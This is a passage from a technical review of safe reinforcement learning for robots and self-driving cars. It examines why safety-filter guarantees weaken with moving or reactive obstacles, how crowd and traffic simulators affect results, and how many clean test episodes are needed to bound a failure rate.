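Zhao and colleagues added their filter to PPO and compared the result with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PPO-SL, an earlier filter that uses a linear approximation of the cost. They set the cost limit for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO to zero. The figures below are averages over five random seeds, given as percentages of plain PPO's results.

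| Task | Obstacles (size) | Reward with the filter | Cost with the filter | Lowest cost among the other three safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 hazard (0.05) | 108% | 0% | 103% |
| Goal | 4 hazards (0.05) | 96% | 0% | 55% |
| Goal | 1 hazard (0.15) | 101% | 0% | 34% |
| Goal | 4 hazards (0.15) | 90% | 0% | 33% |
| Goal | 1 pillar (0.15) | 106% | 0% | 20% |
| Goal | 4 pillars (0.15) | 97% | 0% | 11% |
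| Push | 1 hazard (0.15) | 84% | 0% | 23% |
| Push | 4 hazards (0.15) | 73% | 0% | 33% |

The filtered agent had zero cost in every environment, both throughout training and at the end. On average, it earned 95% of the reward of the three other safe methods, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. None of those three methods reached zero cost in any environment. The filter also kept Doggo at zero cost in an arena with one hazard and achieved the highest reward of any method tested.

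These are strong results for the approach. A robot learning from scratch never entered a hazard, and it gave up little reward. The loss of reward grew with the number of obstacles, even though none of them moved. Averaged over the four matched pairs in the table, the filtered agent earned 100% of PPO's reward with one obstacle and 89% with four.

Every obstacle in these experiments stood still. For moving ones, the claim rests entirely on the theorem and its assumptions.

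### What moving obstacles do to the assumptions

Zhao and colleagues intend the theorem to cover moving obstacles. Their definition of distance applies to obstacles that are "static or non-static", and the speed, acceleration and turning rate in the proof are relative to the obstacle. They describe the assumptions as easy to meet in practice.

One assumption of the proof is that the robot can produce any relative acceleration and turning rate within stated limits. This is reasonable among still hazards, such as crates, because the relative motion is just the robot's own motion. An engineer can check it by testing the robot's motors and brakes on an empty floor. If the hazard is a moving cart, the relative acceleration also depends on what the cart does. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² reduces its closing speed at that rate if the cart's speed is steady, but at only 1 m/s² if the cart is accelerating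 towards it at 1 m/s².

A crowd breaks the assumption that only one obstacle is critical at a time. A designer can guarantee that crates stay far enough apart by spacing them at the start of an episode, but people can converge. If one person approaches from the front and another from behind, braking may be the safe response to the first and speeding up the safe response to the second. The theorem shows that there is a safe response to each person, but not that any single action is safe for both.

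Filters built on other principles have the same difficulty. *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025) proposes a way to avoid moving obstacles using a barrier function, a condition on the robot's state much like the safety index. It describes existing barrier-function methods as either lacking guarantees for moving obstacles or prone to infeasibility when several are nearby. Infeasibility means that no available action satisfies all the conditions at once, so the filter has no safe action to return.

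Another problem is that the filter in Safety Gym queries the same simulator that runs the test, so its one-step forecasts are exact. A physical robot would need a sufficiently accurate model of the real world. An accurate model of the robot itself may be obtainable, but it won't predict whether a pedestrian is about to turn. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, with one outcome for each state and action, and Zhao and colleagues leave the extension to random dynamics for future work.

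Guaranteeing zero violations requires some knowledge of how the world moves. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study a system whose natural drift is unknown. They prove that no controller can ensure zero violations from a single observation of the current state. Under certain conditions, an arbitrarily short history is enough, because it shows which way the system is drifting. But they assume the drift is a fixed, continuous function of the state, and a person can decide to turn round while everything the robot observes stays the same.

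### How much room the proof needs

A straightforward fix for the first problem is to count only the relative braking that the robot can guarantee whatever the obstacle does. The example below shows the drawback of this fix by applying the design rule to invented numbers, which are not from the paper.

Take a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s², and let $n=1$.

| Obstacle | Greatest closing speed | Guaranteed relative braking | Smallest $k$ | Gap beyond the base margin at that speed |
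|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.5 m |
| Moves at up to 1 m/s, accelerates at up to 1 m/s² | 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 s | 4 m |
| Moves at up to 1 m/s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² | 2 m/s | 0 | None | None |

The gap is $kv_{\max}$, or $v_{\max}^2/|a_{\min}|$ with the smallest permitted $k$. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the gap, and halving the braking doubles it again. A cart no faster than the robot therefore increases the gap from half a metre to four metres.

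A robot that is standing still also has to respond. If a cart comes towards it at 1 m/s, a $k$ of 2 seconds requires a gap of 2 metres, so the robot has to start backing away when the cart gets that close. A wall behind the robot is a second obstacle, and the two may be critical together. A larger $k$ makes the crowd problem worse because more obstacles become critical at once.

In the last row, the obstacle can cancel all of the robot's braking, and no value of $k$ satisfies the rule. A robot some distance away may still have time to avoid a collision by stopping or turning, because an obstacle with a top speed of 1 m/s can accelerate at 2 m/s² for at most one second, even if it starts by moving directly away from the robot. But the index contains only distance and closing speed, so it can't represent how long the acceleration will last.

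In a related paper, *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) replace the simulator with a statistical model learned from data, so their guarantee holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty. They explicitly state the underlying assumption that in every state the robot has some action that increases $\dot d$, the rate at which it is separating from the obstacle. This assumption is false if the obstacle accelerates towards the robot as hard as the robot can brake.

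The calculation also shows that a proof's main advantage over a test record is giving the required gap in advance. A warehouse manager who limits every cart to a speed of 1 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s² can work out the four-metre gap and decide whether the aisles are wide enough before any robot arrives. A thousand test episodes without a violation don't provide that figure. But the advantage depends on someone being able to enforce the limits, and nobody can do that for cyclists on a public street.

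### A learned certificate among moving cars

If no simulator is available, an agent can learn how its actions affect the index. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the same safety index as the implicit safe set algorithm. They train a neural network to predict how each action will change the index, and train the policy to keep that change within the permitted limit. The trained policy then acts without a filter or simulator queries.

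Their proof is correspondingly weaker. It shows that a policy that satisfies the constraint everywhere will cause no violations if it starts from a safe state and a safe action always exists. It also shows that training converges to a locally optimal policy in the limit, under conditions on the learning rates and the networks. A real training run stops after a finite number of steps, and the theorem does not certify the resulting network.

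Ma and colleagues tested the method with the Point robot in four Safety Gym environments with fixed obstacles. The policy committed a few violations early in training, then converged to zero. The standard constrained methods kept incurring small costs even with the cost limit set to zero. The implicit safe set filter earned a similar reward but learned more slowly.

They then trained the method to drive a simulated car through a model of a real intersection, where the traffic simulator SUMO controlled the other cars. The policy received the position, speed and heading of the surrounding cars. This time a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. After watching the simulations, Ma and colleagues attributed these costs to other cars that occasionally ran into the tested car after it had stopped. They blamed these collisions on flaws in SUMO and reported that adjusting its setting for cautious driving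 did not help. In the abstract, they nonetheless report zero violations in all environments.

Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the theorem held. The index measures the distance between two cars and how fast it is shrinking, regardless of which car is moving, so a stopped car with another bearing down on it is in an unsafe state. Either the car had a safe action, such as pulling away, and the policy failed to take it, or it had none and the assumption that one always exists was false.

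Ma and colleagues could not include the implicit safe set algorithm in this comparison because its one-step queries require returning vehicles to an earlier state, which SUMO cannot do. As a result, the only test with moving obstacles did not include the method with the stronger proof.

### A shield that looks several steps ahead

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) gives the clearest example of a guarantee that still holds when the layout changes. Dyna-Q is a learning method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and a model of the environment for practising in simulation. A shield, or safety filter, checks whether the agent's intended actions will be safe for the next $N$ steps. If they won't, it makes a temporary copy of the relevant part of the table and revises it by simulating what would happen with the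 shield active. The agent then takes the best safe action according to the revised copy.

The safety theorem assumes that someone has already done the hard part, which is supplying a safety controller. For each state it covers, the controller lists the actions that keep the agent where it will still have a safe action at the next step. The shield executes only these actions, so an agent that starts in a covered state never violates the constraint.

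Jin and colleagues trained an agent on small grids and then changed the grids without retraining it. In one test, they blocked the route it had learned, and the unshielded agent drove into the new obstacle. With a basic shield that replaces unsafe actions with a stop, the agent stayed safe but got stuck. With the predictive shield and $N=1$, it found a way round and took about 6% more steps than the shortest possible path. In another test, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third step. The agent with the predictive shield was again safe and close to optimal, but the basic shield did slightly better because waiting at the gate happened to be the best choice.

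The guarantee transferred here because the shield had correct information about the new grid. Such information stays correct if the obstacles don't move. Jin and colleagues claim optimal performance only when the environment is static, the model is complete and the horizon is long enough. They write that a hard safety guarantee for freely moving obstacles would need an over-approximating prediction, meaning one that includes every cell an obstacle could occupy.

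The number of cells a moving obstacle could occupy grows quickly with each step predicted. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step, up, down, left or right, could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. The test grids have 36 or 49 cells, so predicting one obstacle three steps ahead rules out more than half the grid.

### Assuming only a top speed

Over-approximation has an advantage over the safety index because it needs only the obstacle's top speed. The robot in the earlier example takes half a second and 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s. In that time, an obstacle with a top speed of 1 m/s covers at most 50 cm, however sharply it accelerates. A gap of 75 cm therefore lets the robot stop before the obstacle reaches it, whereas the index requires 4 metres. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the obstacle can still hit the robot after it stops, as happened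 to the stopped car at the intersection.

Several recent methods build on bounds of this kind. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for drones flying among obstacles whose future paths are unknown. The planner does not use reinforcement learning, but it shows what the assumption makes possible. It divides the coming seconds into short intervals and, for each one, enlarges every moving obstacle by the distance it could have travelled by then, plus allowances for tracking error and the drone's own size. Because the enlargement grows with each interval, the drone can pass close to an obstacle early in the plan but must stay farther away later. Some earlier planners used the largest enlargement throughout, which forced long detours.

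Kondo and colleagues prove that a planned path is free of collisions if the bounds on the obstacles' speed and size and on the tracking and estimation errors all hold. In simulation, the drone reached its goal without a violation in every run of the forest and moving-obstacle benchmarks. They also report twelve safe flights with a real drone among moving obstacles. They survey earlier planners such as FASTER, which also guarantees collision-free paths but assumes that space the drone has seen to be free stays free, so its guarantee doesn't apply if anything moves.

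The guarantee for moving obstacles also lasts only as long as the current plan. Kondo and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the drone can always find another safe plan after that. If replanning fails, the drone keeps following its previous plan, and if no valid plan remains, it hovers in place. Hovering is safe among trees, but it won't avoid an obstacle flying towards the drone.

Other methods have a similar gap. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a filter that bounds how fast each obstacle can approach and tightens the safety condition over time accordingly. Its guarantee requires the robot to be strictly inside the safe region for every obstacle each time the filter updates. If the estimated set of positions for an obstacle includes the robot's position, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the obstacle is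 actually somewhere else.

Backup-based filters keep a safe option open by allowing an action only if the robot could afterwards carry out a known manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that ends in a state where it can remain safe. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) applies this to obstacles that may be hidden from view. Its proof covers every obstacle motion within a conservative prediction of where the obstacles could be. In randomised tests, it had the highest success rate of the methods with hard constraints at every obstacle density tried.

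The drawback is that the filter checks whether the escape is safe instead of whether the plan is. Suppose a robot can cross a cart's path with time to spare, but braking would leave it directly in front of the cart. A filter that requires braking to be safe at every moment will block the crossing. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general source of excess caution in such filters and compares three of them. One of the three, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch to its escape.

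Another of the three, model predictive shielding, checks only whether the robot could still escape after one more control step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the planned action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in other states too. At the cart's path, for example, gatekeeper can approve the crossing if it checks far enough ahead to confirm that the robot can brake safely on the far side. Model predictive shielding would stop the robot from crossing, and if carts kept coming, the robot could finish with no violations without ever reaching its goal.

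## The case for testing with moving and reacting agents

Many researchers who build self-driving cars or robots that move through crowds treat avoiding a moving object as a different skill from avoiding a still one, for several reasons. The robot has to track an object's motion as well as its position, and training among still objects doesn't reward it for learning to do so. Pedestrians and drivers also react to what the robot does. And a policy can adapt to the behavior of one simulated crowd and then fail in another.

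### Why distance is not enough

In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train drones to fly among moving obstacles. They argue that a single spatial snapshot can't reliably capture the risk of hitting something that moves.

Stopping distances show why. Take a robot that travels at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds to react. It covers 0.2 m before the brakes come on and another 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.45 m to stop in front of a still object. The whole stop takes 0.7 seconds. If the object is coming towards the robot at 1 m/s, it covers 0.7 m in that time, and the robot needs 1.15 m. In general the distance is

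$$D=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}+u\left(t_r+\frac{v}{a}\right)$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking and $u$ the speed at which the object approaches.

Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.8 m and the robot decides to stop. If the object is stationary, the robot halts with 35 cm to spare. If the object is approaching at 1 m/s, the two collide after 0.43 seconds, with the robot still moving at about 0.55 m/s. If the object is moving away at 1 m/s, the robot had no need to brake. A policy that receives only this reading has to respond the same way in all three cases. To avoid hitting an approaching cart, it has to keep 1.15 m from everything, which wastes a lot of room among crates, where 0.45 m is enough.

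Distance is just as ambiguous when something crosses the robot's path. Mei and colleagues measure this danger by the closest point of approach, the moment at which two movers will be nearest to each other if neither changes velocity:

$$t^*=-\frac{p\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad d^*=\lVert p+t^*w\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the obstacle's position relative to the drone, $w$ is its relative velocity, $t^*$ is the time until the closest approach and $d^*$ is the distance at that time. Suppose a robot is driving straight ahead at 1 m/s, with a cart 2 m in front of it and 2 m to the left. If the cart is parked, the robot passes it at a distance of 2 m. If the cart is rolling to the right at 1 m/s, the two reach the same spot in two seconds.

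A robot without a velocity sensor can work out velocity by comparing readings over time, but measurement error makes this difficult over short intervals. The robot above moves 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so its distance to a still object falls by 10 cm and its distance to the approaching one falls by 20 cm. If each reading can be wrong by 5 cm, a measured fall of 15 cm is consistent with both. Waiting for more readings would show which is correct, but if the object is approaching, the gap shrinks by a metre in half a second.

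Mei and colleagues therefore give their drone the 15 most recent depth maps and a network that processes them as a sequence. They tested the drone with and without the part of the network that handles time, in simulated corridors 30 m long where obstacles shuttled between random points at 1 to 5 m/s. With 35 moving obstacles, the drone got through without a collision in 10 of 20 flights with that part and 4 without it. In a corridor with 25 moving and 25 still obstacles, however, removing it reduced the successes only from 11 to 10. The first result fits the argument, but the second hardly does, because that corridor also had many moving obstacles. Twenty flights are too few to tell which result is more representative.

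### What still hazards leave untaught

Among still obstacles, distances change only because of the robot's own motion, which it already knows. An input giving each obstacle's speed over the ground would read zero throughout training. Training adjusts the network to raise the reward or lower the cost, and its response to nonzero speeds would affect neither, so it wouldn't learn how to respond to them. If a cart later rolled past at 1 m/s, the robot's response to that reading would be arbitrary.

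A static room also doesn't reward a robot for using memory to estimate speed, though memory can still help it keep track of a crate hidden behind another. A more powerful network doesn't help either. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that no predictor, however good, can learn a human reaction to a robot that the simulator never produces.

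Some designers of safe reinforcement learning benchmarks share this concern. Tomilin and colleagues designed a HASARD task that requires prediction, in which the agent fires rockets at running targets. Because a rocket takes time to arrive, the agent has to judge where the targets and bystanders will be by then.

Even training among moving obstacles may not be enough to teach anticipation. Mei and colleagues also trained their network to predict a map of future collision risk, which they computed from the closest points of approach using the simulator's exact data. Without this prediction task, successful flights fell from 10 to 6 among the 35 moving obstacles and from 11 to 8 in the mixed corridor, although the drone still had its history of depth maps and still lost reward for collisions. Mei and colleagues explain that a single reward number carries too little information about where and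 when a collision would happen, so the drone learns to swerve at the last moment. If anticipation is hard to learn from collisions with moving obstacles, an agent is unlikely to learn it where nothing moves, but this is an inference because none of these drones trained among still obstacles alone.

### People who respond to the robot

Shen and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a robot's moves change what nearby pedestrians do, and the pedestrians' reactions determine the robot's next decision. A cautious robot and an aggressive one that start in the same crowd therefore soon face different situations.

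If simulated people always step aside, a robot can learn to drive straight at them, because that is the fastest route and causes no collisions. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) guards against this by making the pedestrians blind to the robot, so it can't learn to force them to yield. The simulator in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) likewise makes the robot learn to dodge people instead of relying on them to move.

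Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured how much this matters. Their method estimates how wrong its predictions of each pedestrian's path may be, and uses a cost constraint to keep the robot out of the uncertain areas. They trained three policies among people who avoid the robot and three among people who ignore it, then tested all six in both crowds. Each crowd had 20 people in a 12-metre square, and each policy was tested for 1,250 episodes per crowd. The figures are the average share of episodes with a collision.

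| Training crowd | Tested among people who avoid the robot | Tested among people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| People who avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| People who ignore it | 0.08% | 2.93% |

A policy that collides in 0.93% of episodes will more likely than not complete a 50-episode test without a collision, and its developers could then report zero violations. The same policy collides in half of all episodes when people stop making way for it. Everyone in both crowds was moving, so adding moving people to a test would have exposed the problem only if some of them ignored the robot.

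The policies trained among indifferent people did better in both crowds. Yao and colleagues recommend this kind of training because real crowds include people who are looking at their phones. But their experiment covers only the extremes, where everybody avoids the robot or nobody does.

Shen and colleagues tested the range in between. Each simulated pedestrian had its own probability of responding when the robot was in view, and the robot had to infer from people's movements who was responding. They ran seven navigation methods through 500 episodes at each of three average response probabilities, again with 20 pedestrians. All seven methods collided more often as the average fell from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3. The collision rate for ORCA, a set of avoidance rules from 2011, rose from 3% to 9% to 22%. For H2INT, their own method, it rose from 1% to 3% to 6%.

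In a separate experiment with the same number of people, nobody responded at all. ORCA's collision rate rose further, to 30%, but four of the seven methods had fewer collisions than at 0.3. AIG-GST, an earlier learned method, fell from 18% to 11%. This may be because learned methods often train among people who ignore the robot, so a crowd in which a few people respond is less familiar to them. H2INT's training ended with an unresponsive crowd. A clerical mistake may also explain part of the pattern, because all six figures for the method DS-RNN with no response are identical to its figures at 0.5.

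### Policies that fit one crowd

Simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot still move by some rule, and a policy can learn the peculiarities of that rule. Most crowd simulators use one of two old rules. In the social force model, from 1995, each person is drawn towards a goal and pushed away from other people. Under ORCA, each person picks a velocity that will avoid collisions for a short time ahead, assuming the others do their share of the avoiding.

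In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues trained policies among pedestrians controlled by ORCA, then changed the crowd without retraining. In one test, the pedestrians followed the social force model. In another, a fifth of them could walk at up to 2 m/s. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision. The bottom two rows show planners that follow a fixed procedure and were never trained on any crowd.

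| Method | Training crowd | Social force crowd | Some people rushing | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' method | 2.9% | 1.0% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| The same network without uncertainty estimates or constraint | 7.3% | 4.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.8% | 7.5% | 26.7% | 18.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 10.9% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 24.3% |
| ORCA used as a planner | 27.5% | 4.9% | 35.0% | 46.7% |
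| Model-predictive control | 25.5% | 10.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% |

Yao and colleagues' method collided more than four times as often in the rushing crowd as in its training crowd. Part of that increase must come from fast walkers being harder for any robot to avoid, because the two planners that never trained on a crowd also did worse. The rest may come from the learned policies having fitted themselves to slow walkers. The social force crowd was easier for every method in the table. The results for groups are the best sign of a learned habit. CrowdNav++ had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across training runs, which suggests that some runs had learned a way of moving that fails around groups and others had not.

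A cleaner design keeps the test crowd the same and changes only the training crowd. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) compares ACG, a program that generates simulated crowds, with an older one, CrowdES. It trained four navigation methods on each generator's crowds and tested them on both, in places where none had trained. Training on ACG crowds led to fewer collisions for all four methods in both test crowds. Among CrowdES pedestrians, for example, one method, RGL, collided in 5.1% of episodes after training with CrowdES and in 2.1% after training with ACG. If policies mainly learned the habits of their training crowd, training with CrowdES should have produced the lower rate there.

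The choice of training crowd therefore changed RGL's collision rate by more than half, but familiarity with the test crowd was not the reason. Collisions fell after training on ACG crowds, but CrowdNav++ also reached its goal less often, as did another method, SARL, among CrowdES pedestrians.

### Swapping the traffic around a car

Driving researchers run the same kind of experiment with whole streams of traffic, often in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that the other cars in nuPlan either replay their recorded paths, whatever the tested car does, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the car in front. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in either mode, because nuPlan's designers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

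In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) argue that testing in IDM traffic hides planners' faults. IDM drivers ignore cars in neighbouring lanes. They also leave large gaps and yield early, so a pushy car can take advantage of them. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced these drivers with SMART, a model trained on recordings of real traffic, and ran 14 planners in both kinds of traffic, counting a replay of the recorded human driver's path as one of the 14. Each planner gets a score out of 100 for progress, comfort and safety margins, and a scenario counts as zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road.

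On a standard set of 1,090 scenarios, 13 of the 14 scores fell by 2 to 8 points. The human driver's recorded path lost 4 points. A recording can't have learned to exploit IDM traffic, so a loss of that size is not evidence that a planner did. CaRL, the only planner in the comparison that learned by reinforcement learning, lost 3 points and still came first. The collision part of its score improved slightly, but it lost points on progress and near misses.

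CaRL had trained with IDM traffic, and the effect appeared only in a harder lane-change test. In dense traffic, its score fell from 66 among IDM drivers to 29 among SMART drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to CaRL's training traffic and call for more varied and realistic drivers during training. Their explanation is plausible, but the test had only ten scenarios at each traffic density, and at medium density CaRL's score rose from 38 to 49. They also say that a lane change in dense traffic is often impossible with SMART drivers. If so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the planner learned poor behavior in training.

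A month later, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced IDM with another model trained on recorded traffic, but got very different results. Both teams used the same collection of hard scenarios, and their scores with IDM traffic agree to within about a point. The table compares how each team's results changed when it replaced IDM.

| Planner | IDM to SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | IDM to nuPlan-R traffic (Peng and colleagues) |
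|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 to 64 | 69 to 86 |
| PDM-Closed (follows rules) | 76 to 74 | 75 to 67 |
| PlanTF (imitates human drivers) | 59 to 58 | 60 to 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | 68 to 63 | 69 to 76 |

The rule-following planner beats both imitators in SMART traffic but loses to both in nuPlan-R traffic. The difference may come from how Peng and colleagues build the nuPlan-R traffic, in which only the cars most involved with the tested car react and the rest replay their recorded paths. The scene then stays close to the original recording, which would suit a planner that drives like the recorded driver.

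The two teams agree that IDM traffic is a poor test but disagree about whether it makes imitators look too good or too bad. Their disagreement supports the fourth mechanism more strongly than either experiment does alone, because it shows that a planner's rank depends on the drivers around it even when all the drivers come from models of real traffic. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace fixed hazards with "realistic" movers, since two careful attempts at realism gave opposite rankings.

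One response is to test with several populations of agents. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a driving benchmark with eight kinds of traffic. On one of its two sets of scenarios, a planner based on SMART scored 38 among replayed human drivers, 24 among aggressive simulated drivers and 10 among cautious ones. The planner did worst among the cautious drivers, even though aggressive drivers might seem the hardest to deal with.

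### How far habits carry over

Many driving policies now learn by self-play, in which one policy controls every car, so it practises only with copies of itself. These copies can develop conventions that other drivers don't share. They might all learn that the car on the left goes first at a narrow gap, which fails when they meet a driver who has learned the opposite. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) therefore treats a good self-play result as a check that the policy is consistent with itself, and also tests the policy among recorded human drivers.

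Some policies pass such checks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests for private conventions by pairing policies from separate training runs and by putting the policy among recorded traffic. The method's gains persisted in both tests. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a self-play policy by sending it back to moments before its failures and letting it retry in a different driving style. All the other cars in training were still copies of the same policy, yet it scored best in all eight of BehaviorBench's kinds of traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that its policy did almost equally well in nuPlan's two standard kinds of traffic, scoring 93.9 with replayed cars and 93.1 with IDM drivers.

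So a policy can work with a population it didn't train with, but the developers could establish this only by testing it with one. Yao and colleagues' robot, with its 0.93% collision rate, would have looked just as trustworthy before anyone tested it with a different crowd.

### Can a robot memorise a moving hazard?

Defenders of fixed hazards reasonably object that adding scripted motion to a benchmark could make the test look more demanding while still letting a robot pass through memorisation. A robot can memorise the movements of a cart that always starts from the same place, just as it can memorise a path between crates.

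*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much predictable motion helps an agent avoid hazards. The agent must cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. The sprinklers' positions and sizes vary between scenarios, but in one version of the task they all turn at 10 degrees a second. A search program given this speed in advance can plan its whole route before setting off, and it succeeded in all 1,000 scenarios. When it could detect only nearby sprinklers and had to replan along the way, it still succeeded in 96%.

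In the other version, each sprinkler's speed drifts at random between 5 and 15 degrees a second. A fixed plan no longer works, so Iceland and colleagues used a different program, which samples possible futures before each decision. With 2 milliseconds per decision, it succeeded in 4% of scenarios. With a full second it reached 76%, but only if it committed to each action for five steps, which let it look further ahead in the same time. When it chose a new action at every step, it managed 16%. Because both the program and the sprinklers changed, the drop from 100% doesn't measure the effect of randomness alone, but the results show that hazards are much easier to handle when their movements are known in advance.

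Advocates reply that the motion has to vary, and that the designer has to keep some of it out of training. If the cart starts at a random point on its route, the robot can't rely on memorised timing and has to observe the cart. If the cart's speed also varies, the robot has to estimate it. And if the test includes speeds and turns that never occurred in training, the robot can't succeed just by recognising one of a few familiar carts. Iceland and colleagues did not apply that last test to their own reinforcement learning agents. They trained and tested the agents on the same family of scenarios, and they say the results therefore don't establish how the agents would cope outside it.

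Testing agents on a pattern of movement they never saw in training is more demanding than testing them on new random positions within a familiar pattern. Shen and colleagues trained only with people crossing a circle to the opposite side, then tested without retraining at a crossing of two streams, in two-way traffic and among people wandering at random. As people became less responsive, H2INT collided in 1%, 3% and 6% of episodes in the circle and 1%, 7% and 9% in the new layouts. DS-RNN collided in 8%, 18% and 27% in the circle and 16%, 21% and 35% in the new layouts. But the new layouts also had 30 pedestrians instead of 20, so the larger crowd may explain some of the extra collisions.

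## The case that no set of sampled tests can show zero risk

Some researchers take a fourth view, that how the tester chooses the scenarios matters more than whether the hazards move. Nearly every test described so far draws its episodes more or less at random from some collection, and a random draw can miss a rare failure as easily among fixed crates as among moving people. These researchers would rather search for a scenario that makes the agent fail, or prove that none exists.

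### What a clean record rules out

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of all episodes and the episodes are independent, the probability of no failures in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. A policy that fails one time in ten will get through 20 episodes without a failure 12% of the time, so 20 clean episodes are poor evidence that a policy fails less often than that.

The usual convention is to rule out a failure rate only if it would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^N$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

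$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Episodes, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | $3/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 624 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Published tests use some of these sizes. Mei and colleagues flew their drone 20 times in each corridor, and CRAX evaluates each policy over 128 episodes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports ten trials with a real robot, which matches the row for ten episodes. One or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path, and it avoided them all ten times. A robot that hits someone in a quarter of such encounters would complete ten without a collision about 6% of the time. The paper rightly calls the trials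 a demonstration and not a controlled comparison.

The upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, however many clean episodes the tester runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. Even 0.1% is high for a machine in constant use. At that rate, a group of warehouse robots that together make 1,000 crossings a day would have about one violation a day.

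### What the bound doesn't cover

The calculation applies only to the set of scenarios the episodes were drawn from. Another 100,000 episodes among people who made way for Yao and colleagues' robot would not have shown how often it hit people who didn't. The same limit applies when moving from simulation to reality. In *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis comparing constrained methods with safety filters, Sauer (2025) computes statistical guarantees for the trained agents but notes that safety guarantees should carry over to the real world only if the simulation is accurate enough.

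The episodes also have to be independent, but in practice they often share conditions. Suppose a team tests a robot 20 times in each of 50 rooms and sees no violation in the 1,000 episodes. The formula gives a bound of 0.30%. But if the danger comes from the room's shape, and a bad room causes a violation nearly every time, the 20 runs in each room amount to one observation. The sample is then 50 rooms, and the bound is 5.8%.

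Training runs raise the same problem. If the team trains ten policies with ten random seeds and tests each for 100 episodes, the 1,000 clean episodes are good evidence about those ten policies but much weaker evidence about the next policy the method produces. The sample size for that question is ten, so the bound on the share of bad policies is 25.9%, even if testing identified each bad policy without error. Consecutive steps within an episode are an even worse sample, because a robot well clear of every obstacle at one step is almost certain to be clear at the next.

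Choosing a policy after seeing the results also makes the calculation invalid. A policy with a failure rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the developer is likely to keep that one.

### Learning where an agent fails

A tester who knew which scenarios were dangerous would need fewer than 3,000 episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) starts from the observation that random testing needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ episodes, on average, to find a failure that occurs at rate $\varepsilon$. After $1/\varepsilon$ episodes, there is still about a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

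Their method uses the log of the agent's own training, when failures are common. The log records the starting conditions of each failure, and a neural network trained on it predicts, using only the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. The tester then draws a large pool of new scenarios, ranks them by predicted risk and runs only the riskiest. The method assumes that the finished agent's rare failures resemble the common failures of its earlier versions.

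This approach needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one of the two tasks, and 3,100 times fewer in the other. Random testing also found no failure in 36 of 50 policies, so a developer looking for the safest policy could not have used its results to choose among those 36.

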